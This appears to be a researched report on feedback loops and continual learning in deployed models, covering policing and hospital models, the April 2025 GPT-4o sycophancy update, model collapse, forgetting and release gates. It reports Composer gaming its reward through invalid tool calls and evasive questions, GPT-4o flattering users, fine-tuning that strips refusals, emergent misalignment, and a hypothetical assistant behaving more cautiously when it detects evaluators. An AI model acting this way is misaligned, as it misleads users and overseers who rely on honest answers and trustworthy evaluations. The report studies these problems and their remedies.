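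The gap was wider in a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, California. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and the other with 379. Splitting patrols by estimated drug use would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

Calls from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. If the Oakland model gave these calls and officers' own discoveries equal weight, the paper's formula would send about 60 per cent of patrols to the busier area, only three percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

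The proposed remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from the places that officers visit most. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and finds a crime on one day in ten in both. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10 per cent of A's records and 90 per cent of B's leaves nine from each. A police force can do this without changing the prediction software, but in this example it discards 82 of 100 records. The remedy may also fail if officers are more likely to record the same behaviour in one area than in the other.

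### Hospital models that confirm their own mistakes

In a hospital, a model's prediction can change the outcome that the model is later trained on. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, and the patient then dies. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, roughly 10 per cent of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted that a survivor would die, they changed the recorded outcome to death, then updated the model on the altered records.

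Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die with normal treatment, and a model wrongly predicts death for 20 per cent of the other 900. If doctors always follow the model, those 180 patients die too. The records then show 280 deaths and no false alarms.

In the simulations, false alarms became more common with each update. AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, hardly changed in one of the main experiments. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while the model predicts death for more and more of them. Updating the model on accurate labels worked better than leaving it as it was in 1997, but updating it on labels it had influenced worked worse.

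These simulations mostly assume the worst case, in which doctors always obey and every false alarm leads to a death. When the simulated doctors sometimes trusted their own judgement, errors usually grew more slowly.

How much old data the hospital keeps also matters. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that frequent updates did no significant extra harm if each one used the original training set and everything collected since. Frequent updates made the damage much worse when they used a sliding window, which drops older data. Training every week on the last month's examples is a sensible way to follow changes in the outside world, but it increases the influence of a feedback loop.

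Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which staff never see its predictions. Such a trial can't reveal this problem, because nobody acts on the predictions. Going back to an older checkpoint doesn't repair the records. To retrain safely, the hospital would have to find the labels that the model had changed. Adam and colleagues tested three methods for finding such labels on a credit-risk dataset, and none did better than chance.

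A model that helps patients can bias the data used to train its replacement. If it correctly identifies people at high risk and doctors save them, the new records make those people look low-risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a replacement model trained on such records can estimate risk incorrectly. A hospital that relied on it might then withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

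### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, encourage impulsive decisions and reinforce users' anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' ratings contributed. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed.

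A calculation with illustrative figures shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer earns more total reward as long as ratings have less than a third of the weight. Above a third, training favours the flattering answer, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

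Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically warn of sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

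The A/B test was weak evidence on this point because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test. The hospital makes a similar mistake when it checks its model against deaths the model has caused.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use had revealed a problem, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give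 more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The feedback loop ran only once, because OpenAI updated the model in separate releases. At Cursor's pace of a new version every five hours, OpenAI could have made up to 24 more updates in the five days between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, and each could have trained the model on people's ratings of the flattering answers.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

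Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a faulty command to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data, so these calls could not earn a negative reward, while ordinary attempts could. Training therefore made other responses to hard tasks less likely, and Composer began to make invalid calls instead. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company noticed the problem.

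In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. A bad edit could lower its score, but a question to the user could not, so Composer increasingly asked for clarification when an edit was risky. Some of these questions would have been useful, and it is hard to tell from a single conversation whether a question is an evasion. Cursor saw through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and it changed the reward. The Tab model also gets a reward of zero for doing nothing, but Cursor wanted that model to hold back.

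Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each trick in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly reflects what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

This last step assumes what Cursor needs to show, since both tricks arose because the reward did not reflect what users wanted. It is also unclear how much users helped find the tricks. Monitoring caught the excessive questions, and nothing published shows that complaints exposed the broken calls. The argument is stronger for faults that users can see and dislike. A programmer will soon notice if Composer stops editing files, but may be pleased with working code that contains a security flaw. The GPT-4o case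 supports both sides, since users in the A/B test liked the flattering model, but reactions after the full release helped reveal the problem within two days.

Cursor expects Composer to take on longer jobs, so users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should make some tricks easier to spot, but the company will have fewer judgements to learn from, and Composer will do more work before each one.

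### Training on machine-written text

Model outputs also end up on the internet, where developers collect text for new models. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for the decline that follows when models learn from the output of earlier models, and they published their best-known paper on it in 2024. Rare material disappears easily. If 1 per cent of a lender's letters are in Welsh and each new model learns from 100 letters written by the previous one, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first batch contains no Welsh. The model trained on that batch would then learn no Welsh, so its own letters would contain none either.

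Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this result depends on discarding the original data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories and had each model write new stories to train the next. The error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers also kept all the earlier stories.

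They also analysed linear models, for which the mathematics is easier. If new data replace old data, each generation adds the same amount of error. If all data stay in the training set, generation i adds about 1 ÷ i² as much, and the total never exceeds π² ÷ 6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. In an intermediate case, each model learns from a larger set of data than the last, all of it new, and generation i adds 1 ÷ i as much.

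| Generations | New data replace old | Replaced by ever larger sets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More machine-written data slows the decline but doesn't stop it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that a developer who can't tell real from synthetic data can still avoid collapse by keeping all the data.

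The largest language model in these experiments had only 125 million weights, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the "original" stories. In a model that generates pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when all data stayed in the training set, and details such as glasses disappeared.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that mixing real and synthetic data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. Both findings can be right, because this paper compares a mixed training set with an equally large set of real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing. In the table, keeping all the data stops the error from growing without limit but still leaves it 63 per cent higher than at the start.

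*Position* (2025), a paper on what the term "model collapse" means, disputes the idea that future models need a fixed minimum share of real data. When data accumulate, the real share falls towards zero, yet the error can stay bounded. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, agrees that keeping some real data makes the difference, and states that even 1 per cent changes the picture. It also offers a proof that collapse is inevitable without any. In its formula, the distance between the model's output and the real data after T generations is at least

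1 − exp( −T² × d ÷ (128π × n) )

where d measures the complexity of the data and n is the smallest number of examples in any generation. If d is 100 and n is a million, this minimum is only 0.0025 per cent after ten generations, and it takes 1,000 generations to reach 22 per cent. A developer could therefore train many generations before this particular result gave cause for concern, though the actual damage may be greater than the minimum.

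A model's output can also distort the balance of common material. Suppose 60 per cent of captions for pictures of cooks contain the word "woman". A model that always chooses the most likely word will produce "woman" every time, and if its captions make up half of the next training set, the share rises to 80 per cent. If the model instead produces "woman" 60 per cent of the time, the balance doesn't change. In experiments with images and text, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that models that sample in proportion like this were often more stable. It also found that retraining could make a model more useful while amplifying its biases.

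### Ways to weaken the loop

Developers can weaken a feedback loop, and European law will require some of them to address it, but every method has drawbacks. The lender could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject. Suppose, for illustration, that the model rejects 10,000 applicants a month and the lender lends to 100 of them anyway. If 40 default at a loss of $5,000 each and 60 repay with $500 in interest each, the lender loses a net $170,000 a month. It could estimate the default rate among rejected applicants to within about 5 percentage points from one month's results, and to within about 1.4 from a year's. The borrowers who default are left with debts and damaged credit records.

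Random decisions are harder to justify in a hospital. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept them, since two similar patients could get different recommendations for no medical reason. A hospital could instead pick a random group of patients and hide their model scores from their doctors. The outcomes in this group would show what happens without the model, but if the model works, these patients lose the benefit.

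Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion immediately before and after they see the prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients, to limit the interruption. The answers show how often the model changes a doctor's mind, but not how a patient would have fared under the other decision. A chatbot company can create a holdout group more easily by keeping some users on a reference version. It would still need a measure other than approval to avoid repeating the mistake of OpenAI's A/B test.

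Developers can also preserve data that no model has influenced, such as the lender's original 50,000 loans, and use some for training and the rest for tests. New data of this kind are expensive because developers have to pay people to write or label examples and make sure they don't use a chatbot. Keeping old records for years can conflict with privacy, which is one reason a hospital might prefer updates that need only the latest data.

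The original data also go out of date. This didn't matter in the experiment with children's stories, because the researchers tested every model on the same kind of story. But a model trained on the lender's old loans still learns that two missed payments are a strong warning sign, which stopped being true during the strike. Giving recent loans more weight would correct that, but it would also strengthen any feedback loop. How much weight to give them depends on whether the recent change came from the outside world or from the lender's own decisions, and the lender may need the random loans to find out.

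## Updating a model without losing earlier behaviour

Even if the lender chooses its new loans well, a model that learns from them may lose what it learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, treat it as one of the main obstacles to continual learning. It also makes tests run in January a less reliable guide to how the updated model will behave in June.

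### How new examples overwrite old ones

Suppose the lender updates its credit model on loans from the town with the strike. One of them went to the applicant with two missed payments, whose estimated risk was 40 per cent and who repaid in full. For a model of this type, training changes the weight on missed payments by a step size times the error times the number of missed payments. With a step size of 0.1, the change is

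0.1 × (0.40 − 0) × 2 = 0.08

and the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.72. This calculation makes no reference to the 50,000 loans that produced the 0.8. After enough similar loans, the weight reaches 0.5. An identical application from the other town then scores 27 per cent instead of 40, and the lender accepts it, although borrowers like this one still default as often there as before.

Large networks forget in the same way, but the damage is harder to predict because each weight contributes to many behaviours. The training loss covers only the current examples, so it can fall steadily while the model gets worse at other tasks. Only tests of the older abilities would reveal this.

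A neural network that forgets a task doesn't always lose everything it learned about it. UC San Diego's *sleep derived how artificial neural networks can avoid catastrophic forgetting* (2022) describes experiments in which networks went through an offline phase, where they received noisy input and adjusted their connections using a rule that needed no correct answers. The networks recovered old tasks that they could otherwise no longer do, so their weights must still have held some of the information.

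Some forgetting is also desirable. If the strike had permanently changed repayment everywhere, the lender would want the old weight gone. The developer therefore has to decide which earlier behaviour to protect, and judge an update on both new learning and retention. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) points out that a system can fail by learning new tasks poorly or by losing earlier competence. Measuring retention alone would give a perfect score to a frozen model, which learns nothing.

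### Retraining on everything, or replaying a sample

The most direct remedy is to retrain on all the data, old and new, so that the loss covers both. If the lender adds 1,000 loans a month to its original 50,000, five years of monthly retraining means processing about 4.8 million loan records, compared with 60,000 if each update used only the new ones. A computer can process either number quickly, but an 80-fold increase matters much more to a company training a large language model.

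*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* describes a model that translates requests for computing resources into technical settings. Finding the right settings for each training example takes a search, so new examples arrive in small batches, and retraining on all the data each time would cost too much. The model is instead updated using replay, which mixes a sample of old examples into each update. The memory holds at most m examples from each earlier update. If m were 50, a lender that updated its model monthly would store at most 2,950 old loans by its sixtieth update.

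Replaying old examples during training can limit how much a model learns from new data. Suppose a model has a single weight, the best value is 0 for the old data and 1 for the new data, and the error on each example is the squared distance from the best value. Training on new data alone moves the weight to 1. If old examples make up a share r of the training data, the weight settles at 1 − r, so a fifth of old data gives 0.8. Full retraining on 50,000 old examples and 1,000 new ones gives about 0.02, so the model barely learns from the new data. Real models have many weights and can often fit both sets of data, so the conflict is seldom this direct.

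A small replay memory can miss rare cases. If one loan in a hundred is for a farm, a random sample of 50 has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. Replay also preserves old answers, which may have become wrong. In the resource-management example, prices and capacities change, so the best settings for a request can change even if its wording stays the same.

### Penalising changes to important weights

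A developer who can't keep old data can instead make it costly for training to move the weights that mattered most for the old task. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ ÷ 2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new data, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value before the update. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's performance on the old task is to changes in that weight. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the old task counts overall.

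In the one-weight example, the error on the new data is ½(θ − 1)² and the old value is 0. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

(θ − 1) + λFθ = 0, so θ = 1 ÷ (1 + λF)

Without a penalty, the weight moves to 1. When λF = 1, it stops at 0.5. When λF = 4, it stops at 0.2, and 64 per cent of the original error on the new data remains.

Larger models can often avoid this conflict by changing weights that matter less to the old task. Suppose the new task only needs two weights to add up to 1, and both start at 0. If λF is 4 for the first and 0.1 for the second, training moves the first to 0.02 and the second to 0.89. Their sum reaches 0.91, and the weight the old task depends on has hardly changed.

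The method needs the old data only once, to calculate F. During training, it also needs the old weights and an importance score for each, which adds 14 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. The scores measure only the effect of small changes to each weight on its own, so they can miss damage from larger changes or from two weights changing together. As more tasks depend on more of the weights, the model also has less room to learn new tasks.

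### Adding separate parameters

The developer can also freeze the old weights and train new ones alongside them, as low-rank adaptation does. In the one-weight example, the old weight stays at 0 and a new one takes the value 1. The model can't forget the old task as long as the software uses the right weights for each case.

To select the right weights, the software needs a task label. The lender knows which town an applicant lives in, but a chatbot may have to infer from a message whether to use its legal or its medical weights. Many systems use a router, a small trained component, to make this choice, and it can choose wrongly. Separate weights also share little, so what the model learns in one town doesn't help it in the other.

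| Remedy | What the developer must keep | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All old data | Computing time; slow response to small amounts of new data |
| Replay | A sample of old data | Some learning speed; rare cases outside the sample |
| Penalty (EWC) | Old weights and importance scores | Learning speed wherever important weights have to move |
| Added parameters | Old weights, a new set per task, and task labels or a router | Storage; lessons shared between tasks |

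Developers can combine these methods. The resource-management system, for example, keeps its underlying language model unchanged and uses a replay memory to preserve what its added weights have learned.

### Twenty-five product configurations at Bosch

Most research on forgetting uses artificial sequences of tasks, such as learning to recognise a few kinds of image at a time. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tests methods for reducing forgetting on maintenance data from Bosch. The data cover 25 product configurations over five years, with a new one about every ten weeks on average. Each new configuration changes what the sensors record, while earlier ones stay in production. The machines generate too much data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain repeatedly.

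The study combines continual learning with robust optimisation, a method for finding decisions that still work reasonably well if conditions are worse than expected. It compares continual learning with four groups of alternatives: ordinary fine-tuning on the newest data, methods for adapting a model to a new setting, online learning, and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better than the alternatives and led to lower maintenance costs, with cost-related indicators more than 40 per cent lower.

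The comparison with separate models is the most interesting because a separate model can't forget other configurations. If a shared model still does better, what it learns from one configuration must be helping with others. To decide whether to switch, a factory would also want to know how far continual learning beat the best alternative, since a large gap over a weak one may only reflect how weak it was.

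The result may also depend on the order in which Bosch introduced its products. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defects in factory images, found that performance depends on how the tasks are sequenced as well as on the detector's design. The benchmark leaves out several problems that real factories face, including new inspection hardware and changing quality standards.

### Google's sleep framework

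A language model loses the facts in its context window when a session ends, but training them into its weights risks damaging older knowledge. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described a method intended to let models keep learning new facts without forgetting. *Language Models Need Sleep*, a June paper by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), gives the details.

The model has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the faster block changes ten times before the slower one changes once. While "awake", the model takes in new material. Before a fast block updates, the model stops taking input and "sleeps", which begins with copying what that block holds into the slower one:

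1. The software calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, to the slower block. It then trains only these weights, so that the model with the update behaves like the model before it.
3. It applies the update, switches on the new expert, and clears any experts that earlier sleeps added to the fast block.

The method therefore relies on added parameters, and a router controls when the model uses them. The developer can build all the experts in from the start and leave them switched off until needed, so the model need not grow.

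In step 2, the old version of the model is the teacher and the new version is the student. The teacher scores the student's text word by word. The student also continues passages that the teacher began, and is rewarded for matching the meaning and wording of the teacher's own continuation. If both continuations are 20 tokens long and turning one into the other takes four single-token edits, the wording part of the reward is 1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 0.8. If they differ by more than a set limit, that part is zero.

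The second stage of sleep is "dreaming", in which the model writes its own practice material about what it has recently learned. The router adds a randomly chosen expert while the model writes, to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the passages that seem most useful for training, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A passage earns a reward of 1 if its copy improves on a test and 0 otherwise, and the model learns to write more passages of the first sort. (Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also uses the word "dreaming", but for organising the stored memory of an AI agent.)

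Behrouz and colleagues tested forgetting most directly with translation from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not seen in training. A model that learned both languages in sequence through its context window lost most of its gains. With three stages of consolidation, the sleeping model did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages. The method also beat EWC and other approaches when models with 3 and 8 billion weights learned new categories of text over time. In other experiments, the model retained less when its slowest block updated more often, which is the usual trade-off.

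To test factual learning, the researchers trained models on encyclopedia passages and then asked them questions without showing the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SEAL is the earlier method by Zweiger and colleagues in which a model writes its own training data.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
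| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming, and SEAL already had a version of that. The test with 200 passages had 974 questions, so chance alone typically shifts a score by about 1.6 points. The three-point lead over SEAL is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. In a test of abstract puzzles, sleep solved 80 per cent and SEAL 72.5 per cent, but the test had only eight tasks.

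The method also raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent, compared with 76.6 for the next-best method. The model still scored 78.2 without the added experts, so the extra capacity contributed little to this result. Such tests measure improvement in mathematics and don't show whether a model has kept its other abilities. None of the main experiments tested whether a model still refused harmful requests after sleeping.

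According to Search Engine Journal, Google has not announced any plan to use the method in a product or reported how much computing time a sleep cycle takes, and nobody outside the team has replicated the results. If Google did use it, developers would have to check the passages a model writes while dreaming, a new source of training data that filters on users' messages wouldn't cover. Search Engine Journal also infers that a false fact would be easy to correct before the model slept and much harder afterwards, when someone would have to remove it from the weights.

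### Safety behaviour can be forgotten too

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken these refusals, like any other learned behaviour. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to make it comply with harmful requests. Refusals also weakened when they trained models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Customers who train a model further can therefore make it less safe without intending to.

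In *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), a company trains a model to be safe, and a customer then uploads data to adapt it to a task. The paper treats any resulting loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. The company controls the training procedure but not the data, much like a developer whose product learns from its users.

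Researchers adapted six methods from continual learning. Two of them, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and learning without forgetting, store no safety examples. EWC penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. Learning without forgetting penalises differences between the model's internal numbers on the customer's data and those of the original safe model.

Three of the methods store some safety examples. One, A-GEM, checks every proposed change to the weights against the stored examples and, if the change would increase the error on them, removes the part that conflicts. Suppose training on the customer's data would raise one weight by 1 and lower another by 1, while training on the safety examples would raise only the second. A-GEM then raises the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. This protects the stored examples only approximately, because a large step can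 increase the error on them even when a tiny step in the same direction would not.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful requests along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. During later training, it penalises the squared difference between the old scores and the new ones. For example, if a model gives a score of 4 to starting a refusal and 1 to starting a harmful answer, and these are its only choices, it refuses 95 per cent of the time. If training changes the scores to 2.5 and 2, refusal is still more likely, but its probability falls to 62 per cent. DER's penalty is already 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, so it starts to correct the change before the model favours the harmful answer.

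The third of these, refresh learning, replays stored examples but has the model partly unlearn before each step so that it doesn't memorise them too closely. The remaining method, MagMax, works after training. For each weight, it compares how far safety training and the customer's training moved the weight from its value in the base model, and keeps the larger change. If safety training raised a weight by 0.3 and the customer's data lowered it by 0.1, the merged model uses the increase of 0.3, scaled by a factor the developer sets.

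Alssum and colleagues tried the methods on three kinds of customer data: school mathematics problems, film reviews and computer code. They used three models from different families, two with 7 billion weights and one with 2 billion. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this rate even when the data were harmless, and more when the data included harmful examples. The continual learning methods consistently kept the rate lower than ordinary fine-tuning did. DER gave the best balance between safety and performance on the customer's task, and also did better than existing methods designed to preserve safety.

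This is good evidence that forgetting explains at least part of the problem, since remedies for forgetting help. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers. Harmful examples in customer data directly train the model to abandon its refusals, which goes beyond forgetting. The harmful examples in these experiments were also undisguised, and Alssum and colleagues cite other work in which attackers encoded such examples to get past moderation.

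The company in this set-up owns its safety data, but many developers start from someone else's model. Cursor, for instance, builds Composer on Kimi K2.5 and may not have the data that Moonshot AI used to teach that model when to refuse. Such a company could still write its own harmful requests, record how the original model answers them, and use those records for replay. This would preserve the original model's refusal behaviour, including any gaps in it.

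### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. When asked a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

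In a comparison experiment, a model was trained on the same flawed code, but the user asked for it as material for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned in the same way. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the deception implied by the original examples. A filter that checks only the code and not the request would treat the two datasets alike.

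The model trained on flawed code still refused many harmful requests, more than a model trained to comply with them did, so lost refusals don't explain this result. But it also gave bad advice to users who hadn't asked for anything harmful. DER with a memory full of refused requests might preserve the refusals without preventing this change, because the stored examples don't show how the model should answer a user who is bored or wants to make money. A developer would need to replay a much wider range of ordinary conversations.

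The finding is relevant to products that learn from accepted code, which may contain unnoticed security flaws. It doesn't show that such products will become misaligned, because nearly every example in Betley and colleagues' dataset was flawed, whereas a company's live data would be mostly sound code with occasional flaws.

### Updates with a guarantee

These methods make forgetting less likely, but none guarantees that a particular update is safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate a region around the current weights within which the model provably meets a chosen requirement. If an update would take the weights outside this region, the software moves them back to the nearest point inside it.

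Suppose the lender can prove that accuracy on its old task stays at or above 88 per cent as long as a weight is between −0.3 and 0.3. If the new data would move the weight to 1, or even to 10, the software sets it to 0.3. EWC has no such limit. With λF = 4, it would let the weight move to 0.2 in the first case and to 2 in the second.

In symbols, the guarantee is that for every possible new dataset D′,

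E[ φ(θ + M(θ, D′)) ] ≤ δ

θ stands for the current weights and M for the change that the update procedure makes to them. φ measures failure, which in the experiments was one minus the accuracy on the old task. E is the average over the old task's data, and δ is the highest failure rate the developer will accept. Because the guarantee holds for any D′, it covers data chosen by an attacker. This would be valuable to a developer who can no longer select every example, since the developer could fix a limit on the damage before seeing the data.

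Finding the largest safe region exactly is too hard, so the researchers search among simple shapes, such as boxes that give each weight its own range. The search alternates between enlarging the shape and checking the worst result anywhere inside it. Simple shapes exclude some safe weight values. For example, if the old task only needs the sum of two weights to stay within 0.2 of its current value, the weights could move far in opposite directions, but a box with equal ranges lets each move by only 0.1.

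The guarantee holds only if the model meets the requirement before the update and the developer can express the requirement as a score that software can bound. Because the developer has only a sample of the old task's data, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate the margin of error, gives 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples at 95 per cent confidence. To promise 88 per cent accuracy, the lender would need its model to score about 92 per cent on the sample.

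Keeping the weights inside the region does not ensure that the model learns the new task. A region containing only the current weights is safe but allows no learning. The room for learning also tends to shrink with repeated updates, because the weights have to stay inside the region for every earlier task. If the first task allows a weight to range from −0.3 to 0.3 and the second allows 0.1 to 0.6, only 0.1 to 0.3 remains for the third. A developer who keeps some old data can avoid intersecting separate regions by calculating one region for all the tasks together.

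Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech detection and adapting models to several languages. It matched or beat the usual methods at avoiding forgetting. But these tasks are much narrower than what people ask a chatbot, and accuracy on a fixed task is easier to score than good behaviour in open conversation. A good average score is also a weak safeguard against misuse, because even if a model fails on only 1 per cent of harmful requests, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model fails on it.

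The average is also computed on the old task's original data. If the lender certifies its model on loans from before the strike, the guarantee still holds for borrowers like the ones in that data, but it does not cover borrowers whose circumstances have changed since.

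## Testing each update and releasing it under rules agreed in advance

Few developers can prove that an update will stay within safe limits, so most have to test each new checkpoint before deciding whether to release it. A release gate is a set of conditions that a checkpoint must meet before it reaches users. Developers should set these conditions before seeing any results, because a team that has spent a month on an update will be tempted to explain away a bad score.

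### From a new checkpoint to a full release

The lender starts with fixed tests, such as its 10,000 held-out loans, which use the same cases for every version. A chatbot company might use a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse. Because the cases never change, a clear fall in the score must come from the model. But overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy for a small group falls sharply. If 100 of the 10,000 loans went to farms, and accuracy on those falls from 90 to 60 per cent, overall accuracy drops by only 0.3 points. The gate therefore needs separate limits for groups that matter.

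The next tests use recent data. The lender trains the model on loans that closed by the end of May and tests it on those that closed in June, because in real use the model will always be applied to a month it wasn't trained on. The results can conflict with those of the fixed tests. A model that has learned from the strike may do better on June's loans but worse on the older ones, and someone then has to judge how long the strike's effects will last.

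The lender also runs the new checkpoint and the reference version on the same applications. If their decisions differ on 150 out of 10,000, an employee can read all 150 and see who gains and who loses. Comparing accuracy alone might not reveal this, because the two versions could be equally accurate even if the new one accepts 75 people whom the reference version rejected and rejects 75 whom it accepted.

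A checkpoint that passes goes to a small share of users first. If people use a product a million times a day, releasing an update to 1 per cent of them gives 10,000 uses a day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses then has a 63 per cent chance of appearing on the first day and a 95 per cent chance of appearing within three days. The developer still has to recognise the fault, and OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update showed that user satisfaction is weak evidence that an update is sound. The lender makes 1,000 loans a month, so a 1 per cent release covers ten borrowers a month, whose repayments will take months to assess. Its limited release can reveal crashes or a jump in rejections, but provides little evidence about accuracy.

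After the full release, the lender keeps monitoring errors and changes in the data. It should decide in advance which results require action and who has the authority to take it.

Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, is quick only if the developer has kept the matching data software, cut-offs and prompts along with the weights, and has practised the switch. The developer must also stop the training process, or the next update may learn the same fault from the same data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on a European Commission site, mentions taking the system offline and filtering the inputs or outputs that cause trouble as alternatives to rollback. To help applicants whom the faulty version has already rejected, the lender must also review that version's decisions.

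### Why an evaluation describes one checkpoint

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain why evaluation results can become outdated. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. If its weights stay fixed, these findings hold until the next version. If CodeBot instead learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, the findings apply only to the checkpoint the evaluators tested.

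Over six months, CodeBot might learn more about attacks by talking with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them, and it might also become less willing to refuse requests. Suppose 95 out of 100 users who object to a refusal have a legitimate need. A model that learns from user satisfaction may start doing what all 100 ask, even though nobody has attacked it.

CodeBot might learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests. Testing more often would not solve this, and could make it worse if the tests became training data. A company can exclude its own tests from the data, but it may not recognise tests run by outside researchers who use ordinary accounts.

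The example is hypothetical, but Qi and colleagues found that even training on harmless instructions could weaken a model's refusals. It is unknown how quickly this would happen in a product that learns from its users.

It is also unclear when a continually learning model becomes a new version. If every released checkpoint counts as one, Composer's five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 versions a year. Cursor can run automated tests on all of them, but no government institute could have experts spend weeks on each. The results of one full evaluation would have to apply to many checkpoints, so the developer needs a rule for when to repeat it.

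### Drift limits and re-evaluation triggers

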